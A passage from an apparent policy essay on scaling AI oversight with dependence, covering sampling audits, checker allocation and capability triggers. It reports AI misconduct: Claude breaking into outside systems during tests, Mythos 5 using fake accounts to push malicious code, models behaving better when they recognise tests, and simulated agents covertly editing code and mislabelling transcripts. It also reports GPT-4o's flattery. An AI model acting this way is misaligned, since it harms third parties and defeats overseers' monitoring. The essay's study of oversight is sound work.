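Suppose that the pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. If the plant also has a separate relief valve that deals with nine out of ten pressure rises, the shutdown system is needed only once a century. It may then fail up to once in 200 times, so level 2 is enough.

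Because the relief valve is a fallback, the shutdown system needs less rigour. None of the laws above adjusts its requirements for a fallback in this way. Engineers may take full credit for the valve only if it is independent of the shutdown system, and the standard's guidance uses the beta-factor model to allow for failures that share a cause. A second AI model that shares 40% of the first one's errors would therefore get much less credit than a relief valve.

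Software doesn't wear out at random like a valve, so for software the level mainly determines which methods engineers must use to design and test it. Aviation works in a similar way. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for software on aircraft, has five levels that depend on the worst effect of a failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
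|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

As the stakes rise from level C to level A, aviation mostly adds independent checks. The total number of objectives hardly changes, but the number that someone other than the author must check rises sixfold.

Aviation engineers also consider separately whether each function could stop (an outage) or give wrong information without warning (a subtle fault). A subtle fault often gets the more severe rating, because a pilot with a blank screen looks at another instrument, while a pilot who sees a believable wrong altitude may keep descending. The more severe of the two ratings determines how carefully engineers must check the software.

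AI regulators can't adopt these standards unchanged. DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to specific code and then to tests, but a language model has no specific code that makes it give correct drug doses. The levels also depend on the harm from a single failure, regardless of how many aircraft use the software. That suits aviation, where one crash is intolerable, but the same approach would give a medical model the same level whether it was used in one clinic or 10,000.

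### Tiers for banks' models

Bank supervisors already apply some of this thinking to models that produce estimates and decisions. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued principles on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. Breeden says the principles are not tied to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

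Each bank sorts its models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality includes how much money and how many customers a model affects, and how important it is to the bank's decisions. Complexity includes how difficult the model is to explain. Models in higher tiers get more thorough validation by people who didn't build them, and closer monitoring afterwards. A model for approving mortgages would normally be in a higher tier than one that predicts how many customers will phone on Monday, even if the second runs far more often.

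This scheme is the best match for subtle misbehaviour, because it covers output that arrives on time but is wrong, and bases the amount of checking on the consequences. It could change soon. Breeden said in April that the Bank intended to build on the principles during 2026, and supervisors have discussed the tiering of AI models with banks' chief risk officers.

The scheme's main limitation is that it assesses each bank separately. A model with modest materiality at each of 200 banks might get a light check at all of them, although a fault in it would be serious for the whole country. The principles also apply to models that banks buy, but a bank can validate only what its supplier lets it examine. In the 2026 British survey, most firms relied on vendors' assurances for third-party AI. Since materiality measures what a model affects, two banks could put the same model in the same tier even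 if only one had kept a workable alternative.

### Proposals to designate AI companies

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that the US government add AI to its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as reported in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The new sector would include leading models, data centres, chips, and the systems that developers use to evaluate and align models. The group argues that many services now rely on a handful of models, so one attack could affect several sectors at once.

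Designation would give AI companies priority for federal help, often free, such as cybersecurity software, threat intelligence and support after an attack. That would help with outages and perhaps with tampering, but it would do little about training flaws, because they don't involve an attacker.

The former officials CyberScoop interviewed mostly expect some form of designation but doubt that a new sector would be simple to create. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted a fight over which agency would lead, as happened when the space industry sought the same status. Bob Kolasky, who ran a federal centre for managing infrastructure risks, pointed out that the existing 16 sectors work in very different ways, so a government can't simply copy one. A programme launched in July may offer a quicker way, since it lets the head of the federal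 cybersecurity agency add individual companies to existing sectors.

A more demanding idea is to treat large AI companies like systemically important banks, with their own supervisor and stricter rules. The British MPs' recommendation was a step toward this. Two members of the US Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, made a similar proposal for cloud computing in 2019, when they asked the Treasury to consider designating the biggest providers as systemically important to finance. The Treasury didn't take up the idea.

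The case for designating a shared supplier for supervision is that no single customer has a reason to pay to keep it working for everyone. A hospital will pay for a fallback that protects its own patients, but not for one that keeps the supplier working for every other hospital. A supervisor could also see how many critical services rely on the same model, which neither the hospital nor the AI company knows.

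One objection to designation is that it may imply a public rescue. If lenders think the government considers a company too important to fail, they will lend to it more cheaply, and the company can take bigger risks. This worry came up with AI in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five leading AI developers and others would take a failed company's place. This argument about substitutability is reasonable for a bankruptcy, provided the others have enough capacity, but it doesn't cover a flaw that the developers share.

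Experience in finance only partly supports the worry about rescues. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators designated four large financial companies that weren't banks: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold most of its business to escape the designation, and MetLife challenged its designation in court and won. By 2018 none of the four remained designated. If the prospect of a rescue had outweighed the burden of supervision, they would presumably have wanted to keep the status.

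AI companies seem keener to join the framework. Marc Andries, who helps to direct oversight under DORA, says some have expressed interest. DORA doesn't require them to hold extra capital, and supervision could reassure cautious banks. This makes me more worried about the other common objection, that designation favours incumbents. A bank's purchasing department could treat the list of critical suppliers as a list of approved ones, and a start-up can't get onto it until it becomes critical. But the duties fall only on designated companies, so smaller rivals avoid the cost of compliance. Which effect is larger will depend on how much banks value the label.

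Regulators can reduce both problems by designating services, as Britain does, instead of whole companies. An AI service could also continue after its developer fails, because another company could buy the model's files and run them. A regulator could require a plan for that handover while letting the developer's shareholders lose their money.

Customers may also become less careful if they think a regulator is checking their suppliers for them. The British and EU regimes sensibly leave financial firms responsible for the risks from their suppliers, but that may not be enough to keep them careful. In experiments, some people trusted an AI too much even after being warned that it could be wrong.

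### Why rules on continuity and conduct stay apart

Apart from the banks' own model tiers and the delayed high-risk rules, most AI schemes that measure dependence aim to keep a service running, while most that examine conduct select models by capability or training compute. The Digital Services Act is a partial exception because the number of users triggers its checks on harmful content and design.

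Outages are easier to supervise than wrong answers. Everyone can agree when an outage began, so a supervisor can set a time limit for recovery and check whether a company met it. To find wrong answers, the supervisor would need access to the model and a set of agreed right answers. The relevant knowledge is also split between authorities. Financial supervisors know which services a bank can't do without, while the AI Office can demand evaluations of a model.

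Continuity rules mainly shorten R in the harm formula, and conduct rules mainly reduce p, the share of outputs that are wrong. Neither does much to shorten D, the time to detect a fault, which is why most of the harm in the earlier hospital example remained despite a tested fallback.

Suppose a European lender's loan-screening tool runs on an outside company's model. The lender lists the contract in its DORA register, and supervisors can inspect the supplier's recovery plans if it is designated critical. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the tool's developer must monitor the tool's accuracy. The model's developer must test the model for dangers such as cyberattacks. If an update makes the model undervalue self-employed people's income, hundreds of lenders could turn away good borrowers even if everyone involved follows the rules, because none of these rules requires anyone to compare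 results across lenders.

The EU could connect the two groups without a new law. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII, so it could add the number of critical services that rely on a model and take the figures for finance from DORA's registers. This would bring more of the models that people depend on to the AI Office's attention. But the Act would still require the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Every designated model would also still have the same basic duties, however many critical services relied on it.

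## How should checking for subtle errors grow with dependence?

An overseer who knows roughly how much harm a fault could do can work out how many of a system's outputs to check. The number of checks has to grow in proportion to dependence if the overseer wants to keep the harm below a fixed limit, but it should grow more slowly if the overseer is dividing a limited number of checkers among systems. But some of the most dangerous uses of AI involve very little dependence, so something other than dependence has to trigger checks on them.

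### How many checks are enough

If auditors check n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the *rule of three* puts the true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. When a share p of outputs is wrong, each check has a 1 − p chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After 300 clean checks, for example, auditors can put the error rate below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of samples that size.

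In the harm formula example, a fault that makes 1% of the hospital tool's 2,000 daily outputs wrong does $900,000 of harm. If the hospital will tolerate only $90,000, the error rate must stay below 0.1%, and auditors who catch every error would need 3,000 error-free checks to show that it does. Auditors who catch 80% of the errors they review would need 3,000 ÷ 0.8 = 3,750 error-free checks.

In general,

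checks needed = 3 × N × (1 − c) × h × (D + R) / (s × T)

where s is the share of errors that auditors spot, T is the tolerated harm, and the other terms come from the harm formula. The same calculation for the other invented systems, with the same limit of $90,000, gives:

| System | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool | 0.10% | 3,750 |
| Hospital tool, twice as many outputs | 0.05% | 7,500 |
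| Hospital tool with a tested fallback | 0.15% | 2,540 |
| Loan tool | 0.17% | 2,250 |
| Recipe assistant | 5.8% | 65 |

The recipe assistant needs the fewest checks even though it produces by far the most outputs. The error rate that people can tolerate is what matters, not the fraction of outputs that auditors check. With a fallback, the hospital needs about 1,200 fewer checks, which is another reason to maintain one.

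Requiring a clean sample is a demanding test. If a tool's error rate were 0.05%, half of what the hospital tolerates, auditors would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one error among the 3,750 outputs. They don't have to reject the tool if they do. If they keep checking and find no second error, about 5,900 checks in total are enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The result also applies only to the model version and the kind of work that the auditors sampled. If the supplier changes the model every month, the hospital has to repeat the audit each time, at 125 checks a day.

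### Finding a fault sooner

Regular checking also shortens D, the time it takes to detect a fault. Suppose a fault makes 1% of the hospital's outputs wrong, and auditors check 50 outputs a day and catch 80% of the wrong ones they check. They find an average of 50 × 1% × 80% = 0.4 errors a day, so they catch the first one after about 2.5 days on average, compared with 60 days when the hospital waits for somebody to notice.

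One error doesn't prove a fault, because a working model makes mistakes too. If the tool normally gets one output in 1,000 wrong, the auditors will find an ordinary error about every 25 days, and a hospital that stopped the tool each time would soon give up on the checks. The hospital could instead stop the tool only when the auditors find three errors in one week. Ordinary errors would cause a stop only about once every six years, while a real fault would cause one in about 13 days.

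| Checking | Days to detect the fault | Harm if replacement takes 30 days | Harm if replacement takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $900,000 | $610,000 |
| 50 a day, act on the first error | 2.5 | $325,000 | $35,000 |
| 50 a day, act on three errors in a week | 13 | $430,000 | $140,000 |

Checking raises the share of harm that the fallback prevents from less than a third to between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The fallback also makes checking more useful, because finding a fault in three days does limited good if the hospital then has to keep working with it for a month.

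### Sharing out the checkers

A regulator or a large firm usually has a fixed number of checkers and several systems to watch. Dividing the checkers' time in proportion to the damage each system could do is no better than dividing it equally. Suppose the checkers can make 100 checks a day across the three invented systems, and each system develops the same 1% fault. The fault does $10,000 of damage a day in the hospital tool, $6,000 in the loan tool and $500 in the recipe assistant.

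| How the checks are divided | Hospital tool | Loan tool | Recipe assistant | Total damage before the first catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33 | 33 | 33 | $62,000 |
| In proportion to daily damage | 61 | 36 | 3 | $62,000 |
| In proportion to its square root | 50 | 39 | 11 | $50,000 |

The third division works best because each extra check helps less than the one before. Going from three checks a day to six makes the first catch come three weeks sooner, while going from 50 to 100 makes it come a little over a day sooner. The third division sets checks in proportion to the square root of the possible damage, so a system that could do 100 times as much damage gets ten times as many checks.

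This rule also works with poor data. Estimates of harm can easily be wrong by a factor of 10, but because the rule takes a square root, the number of checks would then be wrong by a factor of only about 3. The rule assumes that a check costs the same everywhere and that all the systems are equally likely to develop a fault. It also guarantees nothing about any one system, so a hospital that has promised to keep harm below $90,000 still needs its 3,750 clean checks.

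### Faults that random samples miss

Random sampling works badly when a fault appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose the hospital tool always gets the dose wrong for a drug that one patient in 1,000 takes. Fifty random checks a day would take 25 days on average to find the first wrong dose. Now suppose 40 of the tool's cases each day involve unusual drugs, and two of those involve this one. Ten checks a day reserved for unusual drugs would find a wrong dose in 2.5 days on average. Targeted checks are efficient, but somebody has to guess where the fault might be. The random checks would take 68 years on average to find a fault that appears in one output in a million, perhaps because a tamperer wanted it to affect one named person.

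In 2026, Anthropic had to find something this rare when it searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into outside companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

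If each incident corresponded to one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The two-stage search was far better because the first stage removed 98% of the material with little effort. But the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had included the right transcripts in the search. An auditor who samples carefully from an incomplete list can miss errors in the same way. Claude was also reviewing Claude, so it might have overlooked conduct it would consider acceptable, although a break-in is easier to recognise than a slanted answer.

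Auditors can also miss errors in the work they check. If a type of error is so specialised that they spot 20% of cases instead of 80%, the hospital needs 15,000 clean checks. If they share the model's misconception, they will spot none, however many checks they do. Planted test cases, which can measure how many errors staff catch, work just as well on auditors and can also test automatic monitors. A blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that flag dangerous material, that went unnoticed for eleven months. Planting a dangerous request every day might have exposed the gap within a week, if the request was of a kind the classifier missed.

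### Models that behave differently under test

Prepared tests are least informative about a model that can recognise them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than an older one in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the question is whether training improved the newer models or they recognised that they were being tested. Test scores alone can't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for how far to trust the models at work.

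Random samples of real work help here because the hospital tool has no way to detect which 50 of its 2,000 daily outputs the auditors will pick, so it would have to behave well on all of them. That protection weakens if an AI system also handles the records. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which leading models, acting as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and designed to put the models under pressure, so they can't show how often this would happen in an office. Even so, auditors should draw their samples from logs the model can't edit, using labels it didn't write.

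A staged release limits the damage a fault can do while auditors look for it. Suppose the hospital gives a new version of the tool 5% of its cases, which is 100 a day, and the auditors check half of them. They still find a 1% fault after about 2.5 days, but by then it has done $1,250 of damage instead of $25,000. A staged release helps only if someone also checks whether the answers are good. OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o on a small group first, but it measured whether users liked the answers.

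### Checking before or after the action

All of these samples find errors after people have acted on them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event stops managing risk effectively when AI systems carry out their own decisions. For a payment or a deleted file, finding the error two days later may be too late. They also doubt the alternative of having a person approve each action, because that person may eventually start approving actions without checking them.

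Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the type of human involvement to the risk. People take part in individual decisions when the risk is medium or high. When it is low, they monitor the system and step in if something goes wrong. The principle is sound, but it doesn't address how much attention each decision gets. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing all 2,000 of the hospital tool's outputs would take 21 full-time people, while reviewing 50 would take one person about four hours. If the hospital assigned only three people to review all 2,000, their reviews would be fast and shallow, and automation bias would make them more likely to accept the tool's errors.

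It would be better to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, with enough time to consider each, and to check a sample of the rest afterwards. Reviewers would then have fewer actions to approve, so they should be less likely to rubber-stamp them.

### Outside auditors

Organisations that check their own systems have a reason not to look too hard for errors. Reports from users help, especially if a developer pools them across many customers, but users report only what they notice. An outside auditor can look for the errors users miss if the company gives it enough access.

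METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what leading AI models can do and how dangerous they are, is the most active auditor of these models. Its access has grown. For one model in September 2026, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an employee, and could run its own tests for ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

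Giving an assessor more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR could disclose the cuts, but readers have to take METR's word for how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

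Audits can still work in ways nobody planned. While gathering material to send to METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

### Models used inside AI companies

Dependence is a poor guide to some of the most serious risks, including those from models that AI companies use themselves. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model, which would have ranked near the bottom by number of users.

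Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) why models that only a company's employees use need attention. Companies often run them with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. The models may be able to read confidential code, change it and start training runs, which an ordinary chatbot can't do. Nobody outside the company can see them, so there would be no public complaints like those on X and Reddit that exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

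Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, rates catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as less likely when customers use it than when the company uses it internally. The internal dangers it considers include a model slanting safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting a later model's training data.

The last of these shows how few faulty outputs could cause great harm. Suppose that one corrupted data set gives the next model the 1% fault from the hospital example, and 1,000 hospitals use that model. If the fault costs each hospital $900,000, a single uncaught error inside the AI company does $900 million of damage, as much as 900,000 uncaught errors that cost a hospital $1,000 each. The harm formula can represent this with a very large h. But a regulator who measured dependence by counting users, or by asking hospitals and banks what they rely on,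 would miss this risk.

In another sense, AI companies are extremely dependent on AI. Agents at Anthropic already work many more hours than its employees do. Regulators could therefore include AI development in a register of critical services, so that the register covers internal use. Keeping the entries current would be difficult because, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal models have no customers who need a stable version, so staff can keep modifying them. The model that auditors start with may no longer exist by the time they have completed 3,750 clean checks.

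So far, the law does little to help outsiders check how companies use AI internally. Under the California and New York laws that Kwon and Casper examined, companies send regulators quarterly summaries of internal use, with no independent way to verify them. A voluntary exercise helped outsiders more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from the AI agents they use internally.

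### Dangers that come before dependence

Dependence can be measured only after it has formed. If a hospital tool's use doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year, and the number of clean checks the hospital needs rises from 3,750 to 60,000 by the next annual survey. By then staff have reorganised their work around the tool, which also makes it harder for the hospital to act on what the auditors find. An organisation would do better to base the amount of checking on the use it expects in a year's time. A fault found during the trial period is easy to fix because people can still go back to the old method.

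Other dangers require no dependence. In 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to general releases. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one, according to XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

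That developer wasn't relying on Mythos 5, and nobody was acting on its outputs, so N is zero and the harm formula gives zero. A small sample would have been enough, since at that rate 13 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Finding one depended on somebody running this kind of test and reading the results, and a schedule based on dependence would have given them no reason to do that before anyone used the model.

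### Triggers based on capability

The main alternative is to require more checking once a model can do something dangerous, regardless of who uses it. This requirement can apply before the model has any customers. The EU's training-compute threshold is a rough version of this approach. AI companies also set their own thresholds, and Anthropic's cover the automation of AI research and help with new biological or chemical weapons.

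*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR, supports giving capability this role. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

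If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk could rise with the next model even if nobody's dependence changes. This is a strong argument for a capability trigger. The review was fairly brief, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and needed Anthropic's permission to be published. Jurkovic and colleagues add that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, which are unflattering enough that Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for them.

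Capability is hard to measure, however, and it is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to show whether a model was near the threshold for automating research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey didn't adequately support the company's case. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, the upper bound on the share of its staff who disagreed would be almost a fifth, by the rule of three.

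The same problem arose with the July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If experts can't tell with confidence, nearly four months later, whether a threshold has been crossed, it is a weak basis for deciding when to begin checking. Dependence is also hard to measure, but a hospital can at least find out how long it takes to replace a tool.

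Checking models only when they reach a capability threshold also misses ordinary faults in ordinary models. The flattering version of GPT-4o could do harm without any dangerous capability, and a small model built for grid operators would never come near a threshold for automating research.

### Using both triggers

The two triggers complement each other. Capability indicates which kinds of misconduct a model could carry out, and so what testers should look for. A given rate of error does more harm when people depend more on the model, so dependence indicates how many everyday outputs somebody should check.

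| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable model** | Recipe assistant: a few dozen checks and a way to report problems | Grid tool: regular samples, planted errors and fallback drills |
| **Highly capable model** | Research model used only inside its developer: tests for dangerous conduct before staff use it, monitoring of its actions, outside audit | Leading model built into hospitals and banks: all of these |

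An overseer should apply each trigger separately rather than average them into one score. In an average, the internal research model's few users would offset its abilities, just as the recipe assistant's huge number of outputs offset the harmlessness of its errors in the additive score.

Capability tests need no data about use, so they can come first, before a developer's own staff start using a model. Checks based on dependence can begin with the first trial at a hospital and grow with the hospital's expected use. When the supplier later moves the tool to a more capable model, the number of outputs to sample may stay the same, but the hospital has to restart its count of clean checks, and the developer has more kinds of misconduct to test for.

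Having two triggers costs more, and the developers of leading models would pay most of the extra cost. That seems fair for the capability tests, because no customer could run them as well and a developer needs to run them only once for each model. The cost of sampling everyday work is harder to assign. Hospital staff know what a wrong dose looks like, so a hospital should probably do the checking itself, but a small clinic that uses the same tool can't afford 3,750 checks. If 100 clinics use the same version for the same kind of work, each could do 38 checks and share the results. The combined sample would support a claim about the tool's average error rate across the clinics, but not about its error rate at a clinic whose patients are unlike the rest.
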